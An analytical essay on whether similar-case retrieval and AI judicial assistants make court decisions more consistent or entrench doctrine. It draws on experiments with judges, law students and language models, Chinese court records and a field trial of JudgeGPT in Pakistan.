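The French scholars Antoine Garapon and Jean Lassègue use the term *effet mouton*, or sheep effect, for uncritically following a machine's suggestion. *Artificial intelligence and real decisions* (Contini, Minissale and Bergman Blix, 2024) lists the resulting "ossification" of case law among the main criticisms of such systems.

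Some invented numbers illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose that, left alone, 45 percent of judges would choose reading A and 55 percent reading B. The tool shows whichever reading has a majority in the database. Forty percent of judges follow the tool, and the rest decide as they would have done anyway. When A has the majority, its share of new judgments is:

40% + (60% × 45%) = 67%

When B has the majority, only judges who ignore the tool choose A, so A's share is 60% × 45% = 27%. The chance that two randomly chosen judges disagree is twice A's share multiplied by B's share.

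| Share of A in the database at the start | Reading the tool shows | Share of A in new judgments | Chance that two judges disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool in use | None | 45% | 49.5% |
| 55% | A | 67% | 44.2% |
| 45% | B | 27% | 39.4% |

The database itself changes more slowly. If it starts with 550 judgments for A out of 1,000, and courts add 100 a year, A's share reaches 61 percent after ten years and continues to rise slowly towards 67 percent. If it starts with 450, A's share falls to 36 percent after ten years and continues to fall towards 27 percent.

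Judges agree more often in both scenarios, but two thirds of the tenants get out of their leases in one and about a quarter do in the other. The judges' own views are the same in both. The scenarios differ only in which reading was slightly more common when courts began using the tool, perhaps because one busy court had published more of its judgments than another.

Most judges in this example prefer B, so when A starts ahead, the tool preserves a reading that most of them would reject. With 40 percent of judges following the tool, A would keep its majority even if only one judge in five favoured it. But if 5 percent followed the tool, A's share of new judgments would be just under 48 percent, so A would eventually lose its majority and the tool would switch to B. This switch would happen if fewer than about 9 percent of judges followed the tool.

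The example leaves out that judges may come to believe the reading they keep seeing, which would strengthen the effect, and that a supreme court can end the dispute with one ruling. Buying tools from competing companies may not add much variety. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), which discusses AI agents that produce legal doctrine, points out that developers are likely to build them on a handful of models. The agents' outputs could then be highly correlated, and a misreading in one model could appear in many courts at once.

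### Whether courts can break the cycle

Defenders of the tools reply that supreme courts and legal commentaries already entrench doctrine. That is true, and software adds little to the problem when it merely repeats a reading that a supreme court adopted after hearing argument. The reply is weaker where the "majority reading" is only a count of lower-court judgments. A commentator signs the work, gives reasons and often sets out the minority view next to the prevailing one, whereas a software ranking may come without a named author, reasons or the minority view.

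Software may also interfere with how higher courts correct mistakes. Under section 543 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, one ground for allowing a further appeal is the need to secure uniform case law, which conflicting judgments demonstrate. If a tool leads lower courts to rule the same way early on, the conflict that would have taken the question to the Federal Court of Justice may never arise.

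Another reply is that judges can depart from a suggestion if they give reasons. Most judges in civil-law countries are legally free to do so, but departing takes more work than following, because the judge must write an argument that an appeal court may reject. In China, according to the University of Cologne post, judges must justify deviations to their court's leadership before they can proceed. The reply holds only where departing involves little extra work or risk and the judge knows that another reading exists.

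The most promising reply is that developers can build a tool to show minority readings. Suppose the tool in the lease example shows both readings, and the judges who rely on it choose each as often as it appears in the database. A's share then drifts back to 45 percent from either starting point, so the tool no longer entrenches either reading. But the chance that two judges disagree also returns to 49.5 percent, because the gain in consistency came entirely from judges following the majority.

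Judges may converge on the more persuasive reading of a provision if the tool shows the arguments for each reading and not just how many courts adopted it. Such agreement would be worth having, but it requires published judgments that explain the minority reading, and the tool must show that reading where judges will see it.

### When judges differ, is somebody wrong?

Zambrano, a law professor at Nîmes University in France, treats differences between judges as a stable feature of judging, whereas much of the research on predicting judgments treats them as flaws to remove. He studied 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on where children should live after their parents separate. The French Civil Code lists factors that judges may consider, such as the child's wishes and each parent's abilities, but does not rank them.

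Zambrano trained a separate model on the rulings of each of 13 judges, and a general model on the pooled rulings of many others. The models predicted whether a child would live with the mother, the father or both in turn. He repeated this with three algorithms. On each judge's own cases, the judge's model beat the general one for all 13 judges with one algorithm and for nine with each of the other two. With the first algorithm, the average advantage was about five points on a 100-point scale, although the general model had learned from far more rulings.

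The judges also seem to disagree about how much weight to give practical matters, such as disruption to the child's routine. Such matters carried about 31 percent of the weight in one judge's model and 9 percent in another's.

The differences may be smaller than they look. The rulings come from 10,306 cases, which means many of them concern siblings. If one sibling's ruling was in the training data and another's was in the test data, the judge's own model had an unfair advantage. Each judge also works in a particular region, and children went to live with their mother in 59 percent of rulings in Bourges and 74 percent in Montpellier, so a judge's model could reflect the habits of local families or lawyers. French appeal courts normally decide in panels of three, so some of what looks like one judge's style may be that of colleagues.

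Even a flawless study of this kind would show only that judges differ predictably. A judge who always underrates fathers is as predictable as one who puts great weight on the child's wishes, but the law permits only the second approach. Zambrano himself summarises a study by Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta of asylum decisions from Canada, a mainly common-law country. Results for LGBTQIA+ claimants were 54 percent better before three judges who often granted asylum than before three who rarely did. The researchers picked those six for their extreme records, so the typical gap is surely smaller, but it is still hard to see this as healthy variety.

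The best defence of variety in judges' decisions is that the law may need to change. *Judge AI* (2026), an American paper, argues that human judges differ in philosophy and can depart from a rule that would lead to a bad outcome. It adds that judges should stay in control because a social consensus can break down. The argument is weaker in civil-law courts, where judges are not supposed to set aside a clear article because they dislike the result, but it applies well to open terms such as "good faith" or "important reason".

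Whether variation between judges is an error therefore depends on the question they are deciding. If two judges disagree about whether the same buyer is a consumer, one of them is usually wrong, and software that exposes the disagreement helps. If they disagree about how to read an unsettled law, the disagreement is useful for a while because it puts both arguments before a higher court. In custody cases, the law leaves the weighing to the judge, so a tool that steers judges towards the average decision takes away a choice that the legislature gave them. Separated parents may reasonably object that where their child lives should not depend on which judge hears their case.

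### What past judgments leave out

Contini and colleagues object that a past judgment is a poor record of how the judge decided. They observed 47 deliberations in Italian criminal cases and compared what judges discussed with what they later wrote.

In one case, six people were accused of stealing mimosa branches from a private garden on International Women's Day. Because the police had watched them, the judge, whom the researchers call Ines, had to decide whether this was a completed theft or only an attempt. Ines found a ruling by the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases, about someone who had moved objects from another car into his own. The court had called that an attempt. Ines compared it to shoplifting while security guards watched.

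But Ines kept searching and found a 2018 ruling that a theft is complete once the thief has full control of the goods, even briefly. She then noticed that the police had seen only part of the events, since branches were already in the car when they arrived. She concluded that the theft was complete and that the earlier ruling concerned a different situation.

Contini and colleagues argue that predictive systems discard this sort of detail because they reduce judgments to labels and match the labels. The argument is persuasive for systems that work this way, but less so for current language models, which can process a whole police report. Ines found both rulings by searching on her computer, so a better search tool might have led her to the second one sooner. The researchers did not test whether any software would have missed the difference.

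Their other example is harder to rebut. Three judges had to decide whether to believe a woman who accused her former partner of sexual violence. In private, they talked through the couple's relationship and tried to imagine the events from both sides. The written judgment says that her account was consistent, that she showed no animosity and that other evidence supported her, but it mentions none of this private deliberation. A model trained on such judgments would learn the standard phrases about credibility but not the thinking that led the judges to use them. *Judge AI* similarly argues that language models learn the "official story" of judging.

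One could reply that judges should leave some things out of their written reasons. Their private discussions may have contained insight, but they may also have contained prejudice, whereas others can check the written reasons. A tool that learns only from those reasons is not obviously worse as a result. The danger is that a judge may assume two cases were identical in court because their written reasons look identical.

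### Consistent, but unacceptable?

A tool could treat every case alike and still leave people feeling that nobody had listened to them. Suppose it recommended releasing tenants from their leases only if their new job was more than 100 kilometres away. A tenant whose new job was 95 kilometres away, near a sick parent, would be refused, like everyone else under the limit. She might accept the same refusal more readily from a judge who had considered her parent's illness.

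Zhang and Xu (2025), in *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making*, argue that this gap grows as tasks involve more value judgment. They borrow the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between efficient, calculable procedure and action guided by values. They say people welcome standardised procedure in a document search but expect a court to consider the particular person in front of it.

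Their evidence is thin. They compiled existing surveys, many from the United States, which report, for example, that 79 percent of lawyers use language models but 96 percent of professionals think having AI represent a client in court goes too far. These figures measure different things, use and approval. For judicial decisions, they cite a fall in trust in the judicial system to 35 percent, but people can distrust courts for reasons unrelated to software.

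None of these surveys asked people to compare consistent judgments with inconsistent ones, so respondents may be objecting to errors, or to machines as such. Zhang and Xu also assume that language models are highly consistent, although Hu and colleagues found that irrelevant details often changed the sentences models proposed. The general point is still plausible. Reporting greater consistency does not show that the losing parties consider a court's judgments fair.

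### Uniformity as control from above

Some scholars see greater control over judges as a purpose of the software used in China's courts. Papagianneas and Junius (2023) criticise other researchers for treating this control as an unfortunate side effect. Their paper, *Fairness and justice through automation in China's smart courts*, analyses court policies, development plans and official case studies to find out what the authorities mean by "fairness".

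They argue that under the official doctrine, the Communist Party alone determines what is fair, so a procedure is fair if it helps carry out the party's aims. By that definition, closer supervision makes justice fairer. But the party also wants flexibility, because a politically sensitive case may call for an outcome that the ordinary rules would not produce. That flexibility seems to conflict with uniform rules.

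Software can make judgments more uniform while preserving some discretion. Faxin 2.0, a national Chinese platform, gives judges similar cases and warns them when a draft deviates too far from the average judgment. Papagianneas and Junius write that ignoring the consensus could harm a judge's career. In the city of Yibin, another system scans incoming cases for keywords and flags some for senior court leaders, who must review them. Ordinary judges thus lose discretion in routine cases, while their superiors keep it for politically important ones.

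This evidence shows what officials intend better than it shows what happens in court. Papagianneas and Junius say there is no empirical proof that Faxin makes outcomes more consistent. But the fieldwork in the University of Cologne post agrees with the documents. One provincial high court described a move "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person", and judges at a court in Jiangsu called their drafting platform "multiple-choice justice".

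Chinese officials also want supervision for less political reasons. The documents describe corruption and outside interference in cases as problems, and a bribed judge's ruling is easier to spot when software compares it with others. The Yibin system also records what supervising leaders do, which could make it riskier for them to interfere quietly. But these records mostly serve the court hierarchy. Lim and Akdemir (2026) observe in *Same Words, Different Worlds* that "transparency" in Chinese courts means making the process visible to supervisors, whereas in common-law courts it means letting the parties contest it.

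Lim and Akdemir compare China with the United States, Britain and Australia. They leave out countries such as Germany and France because, in their view, European civil-law countries share the common-law countries' commitment to democracy, separation of powers and individual rights. If they are right, the Chinese experience owes more to China's political system than to its codified law. But any court that sends deviation warnings to the people who decide on promotions would give its judges a similar reason to conform.

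## Controlled experiments on judges, law students and models

The arguments for and against these tools assume that the material a judge sees on screen affects her decisions. This is hard to prove from court records alone, because no two cases are identical and judges choose when to search. Experimenters avoid this problem by giving many people the same case and changing only the accompanying material.

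### Lenient lists and harsh lists

The most direct test of similar-case retrieval comes from Tsinghua University in Beijing. In *Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) recruited 94 graduate students of criminal law, 82 of whom had passed China's national judicial exam. Each student sentenced the same four defendants in cases taken from real judgments, one each for injury, robbery, rape and murder. The students knew the crime and the relevant provisions, so they only had to choose the sentence.

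Each case came with six earlier judgments. The researchers took 30 relevant cases from a research dataset and sorted them by severity into three groups of ten: light, middle and harsh. A lenient list held three light and three middle cases, a mixed list held two of each kind, and a harsh list held three middle and three harsh cases. They assigned the lists at random for each case, so the same student might get a harsh list for the robbery and a lenient one for the rape. They dropped five students who finished in under 30 minutes, because a pilot had shown that nobody could do the work properly that fast.

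The table gives the average sentences of the remaining 89 students, in months. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the lists made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

| Crime | Court's actual sentence | Lenient list | Mixed list | Harsh list | p, harsh against mixed | p, harsh against lenient | p, lenient against mixed |
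|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 42 | 32.9 | 37.1 | 49.6 | 0.024 | below 0.001 | 0.48 |
| Rape | 39 | 30.5 | 34.0 | 38.7 | 0.042 | 0.005 | 0.21 |
| Murder | 156 | 136.5 | 135.1 | 161.5 | 0.008 | 0.044 | 0.20 |
| Injury | 7 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 7.3 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.06 |

Harsh lists led to significantly longer sentences than mixed lists for robbery, rape and murder, raising the average by 34, 14 and 20 percent respectively. The median robbery sentence rose from 24 months to 48. Lenient lists had no significant effect on any of the four crimes.

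This difference between harsh and lenient lists may be partly due to chance. With about 30 students per group, the test could easily miss a modest effect, and students given lenient lists did impose somewhat lower average sentences for robbery and rape. For murder, the law also leaves little room for lower sentences, since China's Criminal Law sets a minimum of ten years unless the circumstances are relatively minor, and students with mixed lists already averaged just over eleven.

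These results should be read with some caution because Wang and colleagues made 12 comparisons and do not mention adjusting for that number. The strictest common adjustment would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.004, and only the difference between the harsh and lenient lists for robbery would meet it. One of the murder figures also looks like a misprint, since averages only 1.5 months apart could not produce a p-value of 0.20 if sentences varied as much as the other comparisons imply. Still, the harsh list produced the highest average sentence for all four crimes, which would have about a 1 in 81 chance of happening if the lists had no effect.

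The injury case shows that a harsh list can also lower a sentence. Six of the 32 students with harsh lists chose supervision or short-term detention, the lightest penalties available, as did four of the 30 with mixed lists and none of the 27 with lenient lists. In interviews, all ten of these students said the retrieved cases had influenced them. Some reasoned that the people in those cases had received less than a year in prison for doing much more harm, so their own defendant deserved a milder penalty than prison.

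### One list for everyone, or different lists

Suppose two courts buy different search tools, and one tool ranks harsher robbery judgments first. Going by the Tsinghua averages, the two courts would sentence the same robber to terms about 17 months apart, even if their judges held identical views, so tools meant to promote consistency would have created a disparity. If both courts used the same tool, this gap would disappear, but the average sentence in both could be 33 months or 50, depending on which cases the tool listed.

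Whether people who see the same kind of list agree more with each other is a separate matter. Wang and colleagues do not list standard deviations, which measure how far sentences typically lie from their group's average. But one can estimate them from the averages, group sizes and p-values. A p-value corresponds to a test statistic t, which depends on the gap between two averages and on the spread within the two groups:

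t = gap between averages ÷ √(s₁² ÷ n₁ + s₂² ÷ n₂)

Here s is a group's standard deviation and n is its size. The three comparisons for each crime give three equations, which can be solved for the three unknown standard deviations. For robbery, students agreed more closely when the lists pointed in one direction. The standard deviation was under 18 months with lenient lists and under 12 with harsh ones, but at least 26 with mixed lists. For injury, it was about one month with lenient lists, three with mixed lists and five with harsh ones. The harsh list led some students to choose prison terms and others to choose the mildest penalties.

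So showing everyone the same kind of list doesn't reliably lead them to similar sentences. Because the study had no group working without a list, it can't show whether retrieval makes sentencing more or less consistent.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that most law students have no practical experience of sentencing. Judges also know their local courts' habits and may have to defend a sentence on appeal, which could make them less suggestible than students. But many judges have less time per case than these students, who took about 75 minutes for the four cases and a questionnaire. The next section covers court records, including evidence of anchoring among prosecutors in Shanghai.

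The researchers skewed the lists deliberately, so the experiment shows what effect a skewed list can have but doesn't measure how often real software produces one. But every case on the lists was among the 30 that the dataset ranked as most relevant, so a real system could produce a similar list unintentionally, for instance if a court had published mostly its severe judgments. The experiment also tested only sentencing, and suggested articles might affect judges differently from a list of prison terms.

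Courts introduce retrieval so that earlier cases will inform the judge, which means a list's influence on a sentence is not in itself an error. For rape and murder, the harsh lists brought the students' averages closer to the sentences the courts had actually imposed. Those sentences are not necessarily correct, but the mixed list was not a neutral starting point either.

### A sister court's decision

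Older experiments, which did not involve AI, tested whether earlier decisions influence real judges. Chen and Li (2018), in *The Foundations of Judicial Diffusion in China*, used a gap in Chinese law. Guidance from the Supreme People's Court allows a lighter sentence for a "long-term" victim of domestic abuse who kills the abuser, but the provision Chen and Li gave the judges does not define "long-term".

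In 2015, researchers sent judges at 19 courts a short scenario about a woman who stabbed her boyfriend to death while he slept. The couple had lived together for three months, and he had often beaten her. Half the judges also read that a court in Henan province had recently shown leniency in a similar case, in which the couple had lived together for two months. The Henan court was not superior to theirs, and they were not obliged to follow its decision.

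Of the 407 judges who replied, 389 answered the question about leniency. Among those whose scenario included an extra sentence about the Henan case, 83 percent thought the leniency provision could apply, compared with 74 percent of the others. The extra sentence therefore changed how some judges read a vague term. The effect was larger among judges who had passed the bar exam.

The Tsinghua lists affected the length of the sentences, but the Henan case had no detectable effect on it. This may be because readers of the Henan scenario learned only that the court had been lenient, while the Tsinghua students saw the sentences in six judgments. A number on the screen can act as an anchor. If so, a tool that shows how courts read a provision may mostly influence how judges interpret it, while one that lists prison terms may influence how long a sentence they impose.

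Chen and Li consider two explanations for their result. The judges may have treated the Henan decision as a reason to decide the same way, either because it is fair to treat like cases alike or because a ruling left standing suggests that the outcome is politically acceptable. Alternatively, the "two months" in the Henan case may have made three months seem long. To see whether a judge's role or environment mattered, Chen and Li gave the same scenario to 385 law students, who reacted much as the judges had. This lends some support to Tsinghua's use of students, at least for short tasks.

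### A precedent that judges used but rarely mentioned

An earlier judgment is easier to notice as a one-sentence summary in a short survey than in a real case, where judges also have briefs, evidence and statutes to read. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, therefore gave 48 judges from Zhejiang province a full set of case documents and up to 50 minutes to decide.

The researchers adapted a real appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a general of aiding war crimes by supplying an allied army with soldiers and weapons. The question on appeal was whether the law required him to have directed his help specifically at the crimes, or whether substantial help was enough. The researchers chose this case because Chinese judges would understand the question without already knowing the answer.

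Each judge received at random one of three earlier appeal decisions, which weakly opposed, weakly supported or strongly supported the general's argument. Of the judges who received the strongly supportive decision, 60 percent overturned the conviction, compared with 14 and 18 percent of those who received the other two. A computer recorded what the judges read. They spent 13 percent of their time on the precedent and 4 percent on statutes, and 68 percent opened the precedent first.

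Yet only 29 percent mentioned the precedent in their written reasons. The Supreme People's Court has forbidden judges to cite ordinary earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and in surveys most Chinese judges have said precedent plays at most a marginal role in their work. In this experiment, it often affected the outcome without being mentioned in the reasons, and cases retrieved by software could do the same.

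The design probably made the precedent more influential than it would be in an ordinary Chinese case. The briefs for both sides discussed it and linked to specific passages, which also helps explain the reading times. The judges were working with unfamiliar international law, so they could not rely on their own knowledge. The study averaged only about 16 judges per precedent, all volunteers from academic writing courses, so the true effect could be considerably smaller or larger.

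### Why a bigger experiment found almost nothing

A larger study using the same kind of case suggests the opposite. In *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021), 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States had up to 55 minutes to decide an international criminal appeal and choose a prison sentence. The researchers randomly varied the precedent, how sympathetic the defendant seemed, and a suggested sentence that served as an anchor.

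The subtitle, "No Precedent Effects, No Common/Civil Law Differences", summarises the result. An earlier version, *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020), slightly more cautiously reports a barely detectable effect of precedent, estimated to be smaller than the effects of the anchor and of legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. Judges in different countries used the documents differently and wrote different kinds of reasons, but these differences did not correspond to the divide between common law and civil law.

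The larger sample deserves more weight as evidence of how judges in general respond to a precedent, since a strong result in one country could be a chance finding that fades when researchers test more judges. Liu and colleagues designed their experiment alongside a multi-country study, so the two studies are not entirely independent.

But the Chinese result may also be real. Chinese judges work under closer supervision than judges in most of the other six countries, so a decision that has survived review may carry more weight with them, whatever the official doctrine. Chen and Li's result fits this explanation, although their students reacted in the same way despite having no superiors to please. The strength of the precedent also matters. In Zhejiang, the difference came from the precedent that strongly favoured the general, while judges who saw one of the two weak precedents decided much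 like those who saw the other.

Another likely reason for the clash is how much other material the judges had to read. Chen and Li's judges read a few sentences, one of which described the earlier case. In the seven-country study, the judges had under an hour to read a long file, and many may have formed a view from the facts before the precedent could influence them. Retrieval software could fall anywhere between these two situations. A link that the judge must open is closer to the long file, and a banner reading "most courts granted leniency" is closer to the short scenario. A list of six cases also suggests a pattern, which a single precedent cannot do.

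If the seven-country result holds for retrieved cases, the fear that software will entrench doctrine and the hope that it will make judgments consistent are both somewhat overstated, because both assume that judges follow the cases they are shown. The possible effect of the sentencing anchors is less reassuring, because it suggests that a proposed number may influence judges more than a legal argument does.

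### When the advice comes from an algorithm

None of these judges received a recommendation from a machine. Most research on judges who do receive one comes from the United States, a common-law country, and concerns risk scores, which estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime or miss a court date. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews this research and concludes that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

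In the first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, judges followed the tool's recommendation 70 percent of the time. But error rates did not differ significantly between decisions made with and without the tool. In a laboratory study, people who saw algorithmic advice changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases. In Virginia, where courts use a risk tool in sentencing, its influence seems to have declined over the years. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take these findings as evidence against automation bias, though they want longer studies.

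These findings give some reason to doubt that judges will accept whatever the software proposes, but they may not carry over from risk scores to legal suggestions. A risk score is a forecast about a person, and judges may feel that they can assess people better than a formula can. They may be more reluctant to depart from a suggested article or a line of similar judgments, because these are claims about the law and a judge who departs from them may worry about being reversed. The review excludes legal search tools, so it provides no direct evidence on how judges treat their suggestions. The field trial measured whether predictions came true, not whether two judges would have treated the same defendant alike.

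### A language model hears the general's appeal

In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave the Yugoslav case to a language model and compared its decisions with those of the 31 US federal judges in Spamann and Klöhn's *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016) and 91 law students from a follow-up study. Half the participants saw a precedent that supported the conviction, and half saw one that supported overturning it. Half judged a remorseful general who had later worked for reconciliation, and half judged one who publicly mocked the tribunal. The general's later conduct was legally irrelevant to the question under appeal.

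The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the identity of the convicted general did. The rates at which the judges upheld the two generals' convictions differed by 45 percentage points. No judge mentioned sympathy in the written reasons.

Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o, now an old model, 25 times on each of the four versions. It upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when the precedent supported that result, and about 22 percentage points less often when the precedent pointed the other way. The general's character made no significant difference. The model differed most from the judges when the general was sympathetic and the precedent supported his conviction. It upheld the conviction every time in that version, while only 40 percent of the judges did. Like the model, the students followed the precedent and ignored the general's character.

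The model's decisions were less consistent than these averages suggest. When Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with settings meant to reproduce the same outputs, 24 of the 100 decisions changed. The overall pattern stayed the same, but a defendant gets only one decision. The model also upheld the conviction in roughly three quarters of runs even when the precedent favoured reversal. Posner and Saran suspect that it learned from its training data that most appeals fail. If so, a tool with this bias would tend to uphold existing judgments regardless of the arguments against them.

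The wording of the task also changed the model's answers. When the researchers told the model to consider how sympathetic the defendant was, sympathy still had no effect, but the effect of the precedent disappeared. When they asked it to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar rather than a judge, the defendant's character began to influence its answers.

They then tried newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, varying the setting that controls randomness. In 12 of 14 repeat runs, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. The exception was GPT-4.1, which followed the precedent at one setting and tended to decide the opposite way at the other. A court that changed this setting without telling anyone could therefore change the advice its judges received.

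A second case gave similar results. Klerman and Spamann (2024) asked 61 US federal judges to decide a dispute over a car accident, and found at best weak evidence that the applicable law influenced them. In this case sympathy made no difference either. When Posner and Saran gave the dispute to language models, the models' answers mostly changed with the law.

### Is it better to follow the law more closely?

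On the face of it, the model did what a court should do. Two generals whose cases have no legally relevant differences should not receive different verdicts because one was polite afterwards. The judges' 45-point gap should trouble anyone who cares about treating like cases alike, particularly since it did not show in their written reasons.

Posner and Saran are unconvinced, because the students behaved like the model and hardly anyone thinks students make better judges than professionals. But a decision is not wrong just because students would make it too. Experienced judges may be better than students at assessing witnesses or managing a trial and still be worse at ignoring a defendant's charm.

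Their other argument is that judges can depart from a rule when it would work badly. How much weight this deserves depends on what the law requires judges to consider. They discuss bail in New York, where the law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would flee. In a simulation, an algorithm that predicted this risk could have cut jailing by 42 percent with no increase in crime, partly because the judges also considered things the law excluded. Ignoring other factors is a merit when a legislature has chosen a single criterion, but it may not be when the law uses an open term such as "good faith".

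The war-crimes case lies somewhere between these. The precedent was persuasive, not binding, so a judge could lawfully reject it. Remorse might possibly be evidence of what the general had intended, although neither the judges nor the model gave that as a reason. The judges' departures from precedent were therefore not errors in themselves, but it is harder to defend how they correlated with the defendant's likeability.

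Civil-law courts have a further reason for caution, because Posner and Saran mainly measured whether the model followed precedent, while a civil-law judge must follow the code. The statute was the same in every version of the war-crimes case, so the experiment could not show whether the model would follow a statute that an earlier judgment had misread.

Following precedent closely protects a defendant from a judge's dislike, but it also makes a model depend on whoever supplies the precedent. The experiment used two real, conflicting decisions of the same appeal chamber, and the model's decisions shifted towards whichever one it received. If a court's search tool found only one of two conflicting rulings, a language model drafting from the results could follow that ruling more reliably than a judge would, exposing the defendant to the flaw in the search.

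### More cases decided in Pakistan

The largest experiment took place in working courts in Pakistan, which has a common-law system. No experiment of similar size in a civil-law country is known. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built JudgeGPT, an assistant that answers questions using passages from about 128,000 Pakistani judgments and 943 statutes. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT and training on how to use it, the second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third took only the general course.

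Courts decided more cases in districts where more judges had received the tool with the specific training. In a district with the median share of such judges, about one in five, the increase was roughly 1,850 cases a year, or 6.3 percent. Appeals per 1,000 decided cases fell slightly, but this result is not statistically significant under the strictest corrections for testing many outcomes.

The 6.3 percent is the combined effect of the tool and the training. Judges with the specific training sent about 212 more prompts than the control group, and those with the general course only about 25 more, so access to the tool alone might have had a much smaller effect. The researchers had court statistics for whole districts, not for individual judges, and for only one year after the first judges were trained.

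Nearly 60 percent of the judges' prompts to JudgeGPT asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already decided on the content and wanted help with the text. Another fifth are the most relevant to judicial discretion, because the judge handed over part of the substance, for example by asking what the right decision was or requesting an order with little guidance.

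The researchers counted decided cases and appeals, and checked judgments for readability, length, quality and biased language. None of these main outcomes measured consistency between judges. The quality test compared judges' opinions with their own earlier ones and found some improvement, but a court's judges could all write better opinions and still disagree about the law.

Appeal rates are a poor substitute for direct measures of how judgments have changed. Litigants may appeal less because judgments have become more alike and the outcome of an appeal is easier to predict. They may also appeal less because judges explain their reasons more clearly, or because better-written judgments look harder to overturn. Mehmood and colleagues could not yet examine how often higher courts reversed the decisions, since appeals in Pakistan can take years.

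The trial's design would make a direct test fairly easy. Researchers could give judges from all three groups the same case file, as in the experiments with the Yugoslav appeal, and compare how much the judges in each group disagree. If the file contained a question with a settled answer, they could also see whether any extra agreement was on that answer.

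## Court records from China: similar-case search and sentencing suggestions

Chinese courts have put more than 100 million judgments online. Researchers can use these records to see how judges treat earlier cases, but it is much harder to tell from them what difference the software makes.

### When a judge must search

Chinese judges' current duty to search for similar cases comes from guidance that the Supreme People's Court put into effect on 31 July 2020. According to a specialist blog, Supreme People's Court Monitor, in *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search*, a judge must search in four situations:

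- The case is going to a meeting of specialised judges or to the court's adjudication committee, a body of senior judges that discusses difficult cases.
- The rules for deciding the case are unclear or conflict with each other.
- The court's president or a division head demands a search while supervising the case.
- Other circumstances call for one.

An earlier case counts as similar if its judgment has taken effect and it resembles the new case in its basic facts, disputed points or legal issues. The judge decides whether the resemblance is close enough.

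The guidance also sets the order in which judges search sources. Suppose a district judge in Shenzhen has to decide whether a job in another city is an "important reason" for ending a lease. She looks first at guiding cases, then at the Supreme People's Court's own judgments and the "typical cases" it has published. She then looks at cases from the Guangdong high court, and finally at those from Shenzhen's intermediate court and her own court. Except for guiding cases, she gives priority to cases from the last three years. Once she finds a similar case at one level, she doesn't have to search the levels below.

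This search order gives higher courts more weight, which makes sense if they are right more often. But a judge who stops searching after finding one ruling from the provincial court may never learn that judges in her own city read the provision differently.

The three-year preference can speed up entrenchment or help undo it. In the earlier example of a database with 1,000 judgments, the leading reading's share rose from 55 to 61 percent in ten years. If the tool counted only judgments from the last three years, that share would reach its long-run level of 67 percent after three years. But when a higher court changes its interpretation, the old judgments soon drop out of the search.

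The judge must record how she searched, on which platform, and how she used the results. She does this in the trial report (an internal memorandum on the case) or in a separate search report. The parties and their lawyers cannot see the trial report, so they cannot check whether the search missed a case that would have helped them.

Parties and prosecutors can force a response by citing cases themselves. If they cite a guiding case, the judge must state in her written reasons whether she referred to it and why. For any other case, she may respond in another way, for example orally at the hearing. Supreme People's Court Monitor expected judges to prefer responding orally because it exposes them to less risk under the rules on judicial responsibility.

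Since early 2024, judges have also had the People's Court Case Database. By 23 December 2025, it contained 5,216 "reference cases", which rank above all other cases except guiding cases, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor. The database holds edited versions of these cases rather than the original judgments. A search limited to them is less likely to turn up a badly reasoned ruling from a distant district court. But the results depend more on what the selectors consider correct, and editing can remove the kind of detail that decided the Italian mimosa case.

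### Who searches, and who reads the results

Judges often leave the search for similar cases to others. Yuan, in *How "Case Law" Works in the Chinese Courts*, describes internships at three courts between 2018 and 2022, including a branch of the Supreme People's Court. An intern usually searched first, the judge's assistant checked the work, and the judge then received the results. Most of the reports copied out the reasoning of the earlier judgments without explaining how it applied to the new case.

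Others in the court read these reports too. Under rules the Supreme People's Court adopted for its own cases in 2021, a panel must propose a discussion among a wider group of judges if its draft departs from a guiding case or the court's earlier judgments. Yuan found that such groups are generally very cautious about supporting a departure. They also consider the draft's political and social implications.

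This is one person's experience in large cities, but it suggests that experiments on individual judges miss part of the process. A panel at the Supreme People's Court may have to persuade colleagues before it can dismiss a retrieved case, which a judge in an experiment can do on her own.

### Software that volunteers cases

Case pushing means that the software automatically displays similar cases. *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems* (Papagianneas, 2021) describes how this works in Jiangxi province. The courts' "judge e-assistant" extracts information from the scanned case file and then suggests laws, guiding cases, similar judgments and books. It also records each procedural decision, and court managers can use those records for supervision.

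The Diplomat's *Why Are Chinese Courts Turning to AI?* reports that, according to judges who were early users, the cases pushed to them were often not similar enough to be useful. Experienced judges saw no need for them, though newer judges were willing to learn from them. Yuan tried a Shanghai system a few times and found the results incomplete or inaccurate. The system ran only on computers connected to the court's internal network, so commercial databases were more convenient.

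These problems remained in 2024. That year *从经验理性到数字理性*, an article by Xiao, Ji and Niu, members of a Shanghai district court, listed difficulties with the underlying data, the algorithms and the way judges cite the cases the system suggests. Newer language models have probably improved the matching since then. But where judges ignore the suggested cases, the system will neither make judgments more consistent nor entrench a reading of the law.

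### Warnings to the judge's superiors

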